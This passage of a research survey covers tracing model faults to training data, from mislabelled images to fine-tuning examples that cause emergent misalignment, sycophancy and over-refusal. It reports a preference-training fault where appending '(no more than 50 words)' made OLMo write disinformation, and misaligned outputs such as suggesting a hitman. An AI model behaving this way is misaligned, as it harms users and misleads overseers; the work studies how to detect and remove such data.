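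The method converts the network into a model whose output is a weighted sum of these features. It then looks for the smallest changes to the training labels that would make a newly trained model agree with the expert. If $\delta_i$ is the change to label $y_i$, it minimises

$$\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\delta_i| + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i, y_i+\delta_i;\theta) + \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}c_j\,\ell(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j;\theta) + R$$

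where $\theta$ is always the result of training on the changed labels. The first term penalises changes, with $\gamma$ setting how strongly. The second keeps the changed labels consistent with each other. The third measures disagreement with the expert's $m$ labels, weighted by confidence $c_j$, and $R$ measures disagreement about which features matter. Labels with large changes go to the expert for inspection, along with the suggested replacements.

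Suppose the expert has verified one further measurement of 1 in the example with measurements of 1, 1, 1 and 9. The example has no features, so $R$ drops out. With the loss used earlier, the best solution keeps the three 1s and changes the 9 to $1+\gamma$, or 1.1 if $\gamma$ is 0.1. In the harder case of three 1s and four 9s, where all four 9s are wrong for the same reason, training loss and self-influence ranked the correct values as the most suspicious. With the verified measurement, the best solution changes all four 9s to 1.1. One trusted value is enough because every measurement is of the same quantity, but real images need an audit set that covers the kinds of error in the data.

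Adebayo switched 20 per cent of the labels in three image collections. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for finding the wrong labels, then for suggesting the right replacements. DUTI is an earlier method that also uses trusted labels, but not the expert's notes on features.

| Images | Model guiding | Influence functions | DUTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 0.77, 0.67 | 0.73, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.69 |
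| Land birds and water birds | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.78, 0.72 | 0.92, 0.83 |
| Hand X-rays, by bone age | 0.85, 0.73 | 0.84, 0.61 | 0.86, 0.85 |

DUTI did better than model guiding in five of the six comparisons, so there is no sign that the notes on features help with wrong labels. The notes seem more useful for artifacts. Model guiding had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.96 for detecting examples where a network relied on an artifact, compared with 0.56 to 0.77 for a method that flags a simple model's mistakes, though that method had no expert notes to work from. Adebayo reports no trial of how long experts take to annotate an audit set or how often they disagree, so it is unclear whether model guiding saves any work.

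### What developers do with explanations, and what they ask for

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification in Computer Vision Models?*, watched 18 machine-learning practitioners look for faults in a classifier of ten bird species. The researchers had planted the faults by choosing which photos to train it on. For instance, every training photo of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and the pine grosbeaks were all red males, though the females are yellow. The participants had an hour with an interface that offered saliency maps, summaries in words of the features the classifier used, and a table of its mistakes.

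Participants found 3.5 faults on average, with a fault counted as half if they suggested no suitable repair, and the best found seven. Their suggestions were often specific, such as treating male and female grosbeaks as separate classes. But they rarely thought to look for faults behind *correct* predictions until the researchers prompted them. For example, they saw no problem when the network recognised a woodpecker by the cactus in the photo. Some assumed that whatever the map highlighted in a correctly classified photo must be a proper feature. Others formed a theory from a few photos and never checked it. One decided that the network relied too much on colour in general and stopped looking for anything else.

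Participants with the most experience in computer vision mostly stayed with saliency maps, which they already knew. All but one participant preferred pictures to text. The study had no condition without explanations, and none of the planted faults was a wrong label, so it shows how people use these tools but not how much the tools help them correct labels.

In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) asked what developers would want from scores for training examples. None of the ten people they interviewed had heard of such scores, though two mentioned wrong labels as a cause of errors. The researchers then gave 31 developers a mock debugging tool showing a misclassified bird and a faulty credit decision. For each case, the developers chose how many training examples to see, up to ten, and what the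 scores should measure.

Participants asked for all ten examples in 64 per cent of the choices, and nobody asked for just one. Some might have wanted more than ten. In 39 per cent of choices they wanted the scores to measure the effect of giving examples more weight, in 38 per cent the effect of removing them, and in 23 per cent the effect of changing their labels. The reasons they gave suggest that this depended on what they thought had caused the error. For example, one participant who suspected that the photos had too little variety wanted to know what adding data would do.

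Developers also wanted scores that were stable enough to act on, and some preferred larger groups for this reason. This is reasonable, since removing one image often has a smaller effect than changing the random seed. However, developers expressed these preferences while using a mock tool, and some participants simply tried every setting and submitted the one with the largest performance gain.

### The missing comparison

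No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared people correcting the same labels with and without explanations. The closest recent study is *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), in which people labelled tweets with a language model and revised its instructions as they went. Some saw the model's explanations and others did not. Participants wanted the explanations, but seeing them sometimes brought people's labels closer to the model's, which improves the labels only when the model is right.

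An older experiment, in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020), gives more reason for caution. Crowd workers labelled customers as having high or low incomes. One group saw only the customer's profile, another also saw a model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) reports that the model improved about equally in all three groups. However, among people who knew little about the task, who are also the most likely to need help with a label, explanations increased acceptance of wrong predictions.

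Studies of healthcare experts editing training data suggest that the kind of explanation matters. In *EXMOS* (2024), the experts could drop columns, exclude patients (such as those over 80) or accept automatic corrections before the model was retrained. *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies* (2023) found that explanations of the model alone did not guide them well enough, while explanations of the data helped them understand what their edits changed. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) compares manual and automated fixes, not different kinds of explanation. In *LabelAId* (2024), a 34-person study of automatic warnings during labelling, one participant asked for a reason with each warning, but the study did not test whether reasons would help.

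The missing trial would give everyone the same queue of suspicious labels from a dataset that experts had already audited, such as the scanned tobacco documents. One group would see only each example, its recorded label and the model's suggestion. Other groups would also see the nearest training examples, a conflicting example or a saliency map. A further group should see randomly chosen training examples, because any extra material might make people slow down and think. This may have happened with the students who searched film reviews for planted words.

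The researchers would count the wrong labels that people fixed and the correct ones they made wrong, record the time taken, and test a model retrained on each group's labels. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, detecting a 5-point difference 80% of the time would take about 90 people per group, many more than any study of these correction tools has had. People would also have to do better than a program that accepts every suggestion without showing anyone an explanation. If 18 of every 100 flagged labels are correct, that program makes those 18 wrong and fixes at most the other 82.

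## Finding harmful fine-tuning examples for language models

All the correction tools so far look for a wrong label, but most of the data that shape a chatbot have no labels. Developers fine-tune a language model, which means they continue training a model that can already write, on prompts paired with responses. For a prompt $x$ and a response made of words $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the loss adds up the cost of each word given the ones before it:

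$$\ell(x, y) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The goal is to find harmful examples, because even a response that is exactly what the developer meant to include can teach the model something bad.

### Narrow data, broad damage

The clearest case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly bad data starts behaving badly in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, up from 0, on a selected set of questions, most of them unrelated to code. Models fine-tuned on this kind of narrow data gave answers such as advising someone fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman.

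Fine-tuning on the same code caused no such damage when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, such as for teaching. The harm therefore depends on the prompt and response together, and a reviewer who checked only the responses could not tell the two datasets apart.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extended the finding to bad advice. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of several domains, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer caused misalignment, and the subtly wrong answers caused slightly more.

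### Which bad advice does the damage

Every example in such a dataset is bad, but some may do more harm than others. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested this on wrong advice about cars, careers and education. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples from one domain at a time. Every fine-tuned model answered 44 questions ten times each. Another language model scored each answer from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9, and they counted scores below 3 as misaligned.

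To rank the training examples, they needed a single quantity that stands for misalignment. In simplified form, it is

$$\phi(\theta) = \sum_q \sum_k (\bar s_q - s_{qk}) \log p_\theta(r_{qk} \mid q)$$

where $s_{qk}$ is the score of answer $r_{qk}$ to question $q$, and $\bar s_q$ is the average score for that question. If two answers to "hey I feel bored" score 1 and 9, their weights are $+4$ and $-4$. Anything the two answers share, such as being in English, largely cancels out. The influence of a training example is then the usual formula with $\phi$ in place of the test loss.

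They approximated $H^{-1}$ with EK-FAC, a method that is practical for large networks, and also tried the simpler gradient cosine. Then they removed a fifth of the examples and retrained 12 times with different seeds and data orders. These are the results for career advice:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
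| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20% according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful 20% according to WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard is a language model trained to recognise harmful requests and responses. It rated all the advice harmful, so the researchers ranked examples by how confident it was. An example's length and training loss predicted little.

The influence scores are clearly informative, and not only at the extremes. When Paulo and colleagues trained models on separate tenths of the data, the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. Some of the difference may reflect how well the models learned to give bad advice in the first place. Models trained on the least influential fifth gave bad advice in the original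 domain slightly less than 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 95 per cent for models trained on all the data.

Deleting the top fifth does little to repair the model, though, because a model that misbehaves 40 per cent of the time is no more usable than one that misbehaves 45 per cent of the time. A developer who knew the whole dataset was bad advice would throw it all away. A mixture of good and bad advice is more realistic. Paulo and colleagues also trained on an even mix, where WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.9998, against 0.917 for EK-FAC). Removing the worst fifth by either ranking reduced misalignment by a similar amount, with EK-FAC slightly ahead. Even a perfect ranking leaves 37.5 per cent bad advice after a cut of that size, but a developer using WildGuard's ranking could delete the bad half instead.

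The rankings were fairly repeatable across seeds of the same model, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, about as high as the gradient cosine reached on handwritten digits. Correlations between different models were much lower, mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for car advice and sometimes below zero for the other two domains. A ranking from another model still helped, but usually less than one computed on the model being trained, so a published list of "worst examples" would be much less useful to someone training a different model.

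### What a reader can learn from the top ten

Paulo and colleagues list the ten most and ten least influential examples of career advice. The top ten include telling a would-be programmer to learn COBOL or get a certificate in typewriting, and telling a job applicant to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. The bottom ten include recommending a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years' experience who wants an advanced one.

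The researchers had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, overconfidence, subtlety and other properties. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, which might suggest that blatant errors do the most harm. But choosing training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence. The conclusion also fits poorly with the earlier finding that subtly wrong answers are slightly worse. That comparison is loose, because the models differ and some of the least influential advice is so mild that it may be less wrong than the "subtle" answers.

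Four of the top ten examples tell the user not to bother with courses or certificates, but so do two of the bottom ten. A developer who read only the top of the list would miss this and could mistake the advice for another sign of influence. Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing account of what makes an example influential.

### A direction in place of a test answer

An influence score for one test answer depends on that answer's exact words, so the top training examples may share its vocabulary and nothing else. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the probability of the answer with the strength of a trait inside the network. Let $a(x)$ be the activations of one layer and $v$ a direction that stands for the trait, such as "evil". Researchers can find such a direction by subtracting averages, as ConEx does for "yellow beak". The trait's strength is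 $f_v(x) = v^\top a(x)$, and the influence of a training example is

$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z)$$

The paper omits the minus sign, but with it, a positive score means that giving the example more weight strengthens the trait. The method still needs a test answer to run through the model, but the wording of that answer should matter less.

Kowal and colleagues then simplify the formula in three rough steps. They replace $H$ with the identity matrix. They do the same with the matrix that describes how far a parameter change caused by the training example carries over to the test answer. What remains is $-v^\top\nabla_a\ell(z)$, the push that training gives to the activations along $v$. Finally, they assume that training pushes the activations from those of the model's own answer $y'$ towards those of the training answer $y$, which gives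 the projection difference:

$$v^\top\big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big]$$

Dropping the model's own answer leaves $v^\top a(x, y)$, which they call the vector filter.

Suppose $v = (1, 0)$ and two training answers both have activations $(0.9, 0.4)$. One is cruel advice to someone who asked for help, and the model's own answer would have activations $(0.2, 0.5)$. The other is a villain's speech for a play, and the model's own speech would have activations $(0.8, 0.3)$. The vector filter scores both training answers 0.9. The projection difference is 0.7 for the advice but only 0.1 for the speech, because the model has little to learn from the speech.

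| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

At these speeds, processing 260,000 examples would take about four hours with the vector filter and three and a half days with Concept Influence, plus the time to approximate $H^{-1}$.

The researchers tested the methods on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The researchers removed the top-ranked examples, retrained the model, and had a language model rate it from 0 to 100 for a trait such as "evil". For that trait in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The vector filter did well on opinions and medical advice but sometimes failed completely on mathematics. The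 second simplification should hurt most there, because it ignores how learning bad arithmetic could affect answers on other subjects. For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, the projection difference beat Concept Influence on opinions and medical advice.

They also tested the methods on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations that is 2 to 3 per cent toxic. Training on all of it raised a base model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 per cent that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The vector filter, which needs the least compute, did best, but the harm was small to begin with. Some of the improvement may also come from training on less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of data used.

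### More readable, or only easier to label?

Kowal and colleagues group examples by theme, arguing that people who read a list of top examples are prone to confirmation bias. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Each feature has a short description based on the texts that activate it. For a violent answer to a question about revenge, ordinary influence functions pointed to groups such as "legal terms" and "tax relief", while Concept Influence pointed to slavery, conspiracy theories and criminality. Removing whole groups chosen by Concept Influence also changed the evil score more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions.

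The second list looks much more sensible. But the groups came from a Gemma model's features, while the model being studied was Qwen2.5-7B, so the descriptions reflect what the texts are about, not what Qwen learned from them. Kowal and colleagues also report that their top group scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group for influence functions, but that ratio means little because one method measures changes in loss and the other measures changes in an activation.

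A sensible theme is not enough to identify a cause, as Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They identified features that produce misalignment when artificially strengthened. Strengthening one, described as a harmful jailbreak persona, made an otherwise well-behaved model give misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated such features, and found stories about villains and domination at the top. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The form of the text or its machine-written phrasing must therefore matter, and neither would appear in a label such as "villains".

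Kowal and colleagues report no test with people, so nobody knows whether the named groups help developers choose which examples to remove better than a plain list would. A fair test would show people either the groups or the top examples, ask them to predict which of several subsets would improve the model most if removed, and check their predictions by retraining the model without each subset. Without such a test, the safest reading is that naming a trait makes the search easier to specify, and that the labels on the results are guesses to check.

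### Preference pairs and swapped responses

After fine-tuning on single responses, many developers train on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected. A method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one. The accepted and rejected marks act somewhat like a label, so they can be the wrong way round.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Xiao and Aranguri (2026), investigates a fault that nobody planted. Before DPO, OLMo 2 7B refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused, unless the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", in which case it complied 95 per cent of the time. To trace the fault, they averaged the difference in activations between the new and old responses over 150 such prompts, and compared it with the difference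 within each training pair:

$$u = \frac{1}{150}\sum_j \big[a(p_j, r_j^{\text{after}}) - a(p_j, r_j^{\text{before}})\big], \qquad d_i = a(x_i, y_i^{\text{accepted}}) - a(x_i, y_i^{\text{rejected}})$$

The score of pair $i$ is the cosine between $u$ and $d_i$. The top-scoring pairs contained crude or explicit requests where the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. Anyone can see this by reading the pairs, without labels or heat maps.

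Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs out of 378,000 and retraining reduced harmful responses by 63 per cent, more than when the pairs were ranked by gradients or by a language model's toxicity scores. Those two rankings did better when the fewest pairs were removed. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in the same 30,000 pairs, instead of removing them, reduced harmful responses by 78 per cent, with a small loss in mathematics performance. Removing every pair with a response from any of four of the 20 models that wrote the responses reduced harmful responses by 84 per cent. This method is much less selective, since it would discard about 37 per cent of the data if all 20 models contributed equally.

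Ranking the dataset cost about $30 with the activation method, $320 with gradients and $500 with the language model. The $30 excludes the cost of constructing $u$. To find 150 clean prompts, the researchers generated 8,000 and sampled 100 responses to each, with and without the added instruction, from the model before and after DPO. That makes 3.2 million responses for a language model to score, about four times as many as in the $500 ranking. Someone who already had good examples of the fault would save most of that expense.

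All of this starts from a known fault, but Goodfire also grouped random prompts and training pairs by similarity to find changes that nobody had thought to look for. In a follow-up, *Predictive data debugging*, Goodfire examined about 260,000 pairs in Dolci, a dataset used to train the newer OLMo models. Ai2, the institute that makes those models, describes one discovery that no ordinary test set would cover: training had made OLMo more willing to write stories in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish.

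### When no small group of examples is responsible

The same activation method failed on sycophancy. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For OLMo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12 to 32 per cent during DPO on Dolci. Removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs did not lower the rate.

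Reading the pairs would not have helped either. Only 11 of them involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the fault. A language model rated all the pairs and labelled 5.9 per cent of accepted responses and 6.4 per cent of rejected ones as agreeing with the user. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was usually the rejected one.

The cause was the choice of models that wrote the responses. In half the dataset, a large Qwen model wrote every accepted response and a small one every rejected response, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic on the same test. Training on that half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35 per cent, and reversing the accepted and rejected responses lowered it to 0.6 per cent. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between their sycophancy rates explained 76 per cent of the variation in the student's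 rate. Blank and colleagues suggest drawing both kinds of response from models that are about equally sycophantic. Reversing every pair would also teach the student to prefer worse answers.

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a July 2026 post by Lee, Rosser and colleagues, reports similar failures for ordinary fine-tuning. They trained OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and tried to find which ones caused habits such as telling users "your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the examples contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern". Yet the model said it no less often after they removed the 10 per cent of examples ranked highest by any of their methods, which included influence functions, activation directions and a language model's ratings. For most habits, no method beat removing examples at random, with the main exception being the refusal of harmful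 requests.

Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the habits. The researchers suspect that the model had already learned how a chatbot talks from earlier training data, and that almost any fine-tuning brings this out. If so, the source of the habits isn't in the fine-tuning set.

This suggests retraining on a small random part of the data, or on a part that seems irrelevant, before ranking any examples. If the fault comes back at full strength, deleting a few thousand examples is unlikely to remove it. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, 75,000 random pairs were enough to reproduce the full effect.

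### A language model that reads the examples

Before their main experiment, Lee and colleagues checked that their methods could find bad data. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each ranking, they used it to remove half of the mixture and then retrained.

| Ranking | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
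| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Direction for the trait | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 5,837 | 0.0% |

A language model given a description of the trait found nearly all the bad advice, and removing the examples it flagged eliminated the misalignment. Influence functions barely improved on random removal. They found more bad examples than ranking by activations did, but left twice as much misalignment.

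For data that look bad, then, the baseline to beat is a language model that reads and scores the examples. *Concept Influence* compares its methods with influence functions but not with such a model, although one should do well on its four artificial datasets. Goodfire's study does include this baseline and beats it when larger amounts of data are removed, but the model scored toxicity in general. Adding instruction-following to the scoring criteria made no difference.

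### Rewriting the response

Deleting an example only removes what it taught. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) asked whether changing the response works better. They targeted abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they used influence functions to pick the 2.5 per cent of fine-tuning examples that most helped or most hurt abstention. In one "harmful" example, the question is whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response makes up a comparison.

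Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing their responses with statements that the question can't be answered raised abstention in all four models, and raised it more than making the same change to random examples. Replacing the responses with confident answers lowered abstention.

They repeated the test with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. In this table, higher scores are better:

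| Change to the training data | WildJailbreak, harmful requests | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| "Harmful" examples deleted | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.516 |
| "Helpful" examples given double weight | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| "Helpful" examples rewritten as refusals | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Random examples rewritten as refusals | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |

XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, and Luo and colleagues interpret the fall to 0.252 as excessive refusal. Excessive refusal probably explains part of the fall, but rewriting the same examples to *discourage* refusal also gave 0.252, so something else must affect the score.

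These results do not show that the selected examples caused the original fault. Rewriting worked even on examples that already helped, because it adds hundreds or thousands of new examples of the desired behaviour. Influence scores were still useful for finding where such rewrites have the most effect. Picking examples by a direction for "unanswerable" worked less well for strengthening abstention, probably because many of the top examples already declined to answer, which left little to rewrite. The vector filter could have the same weakness, since it scores texts by how close they are to the trait, not by how much changing them would help.

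Rewriting an example also requires knowing what a better response would be. This is easy when a stock refusal will do, and easier still when a preference pair is reversed and only needs swapping. It is harder for the sycophancy in Dolci, because no individual response contains a sentence to correct.
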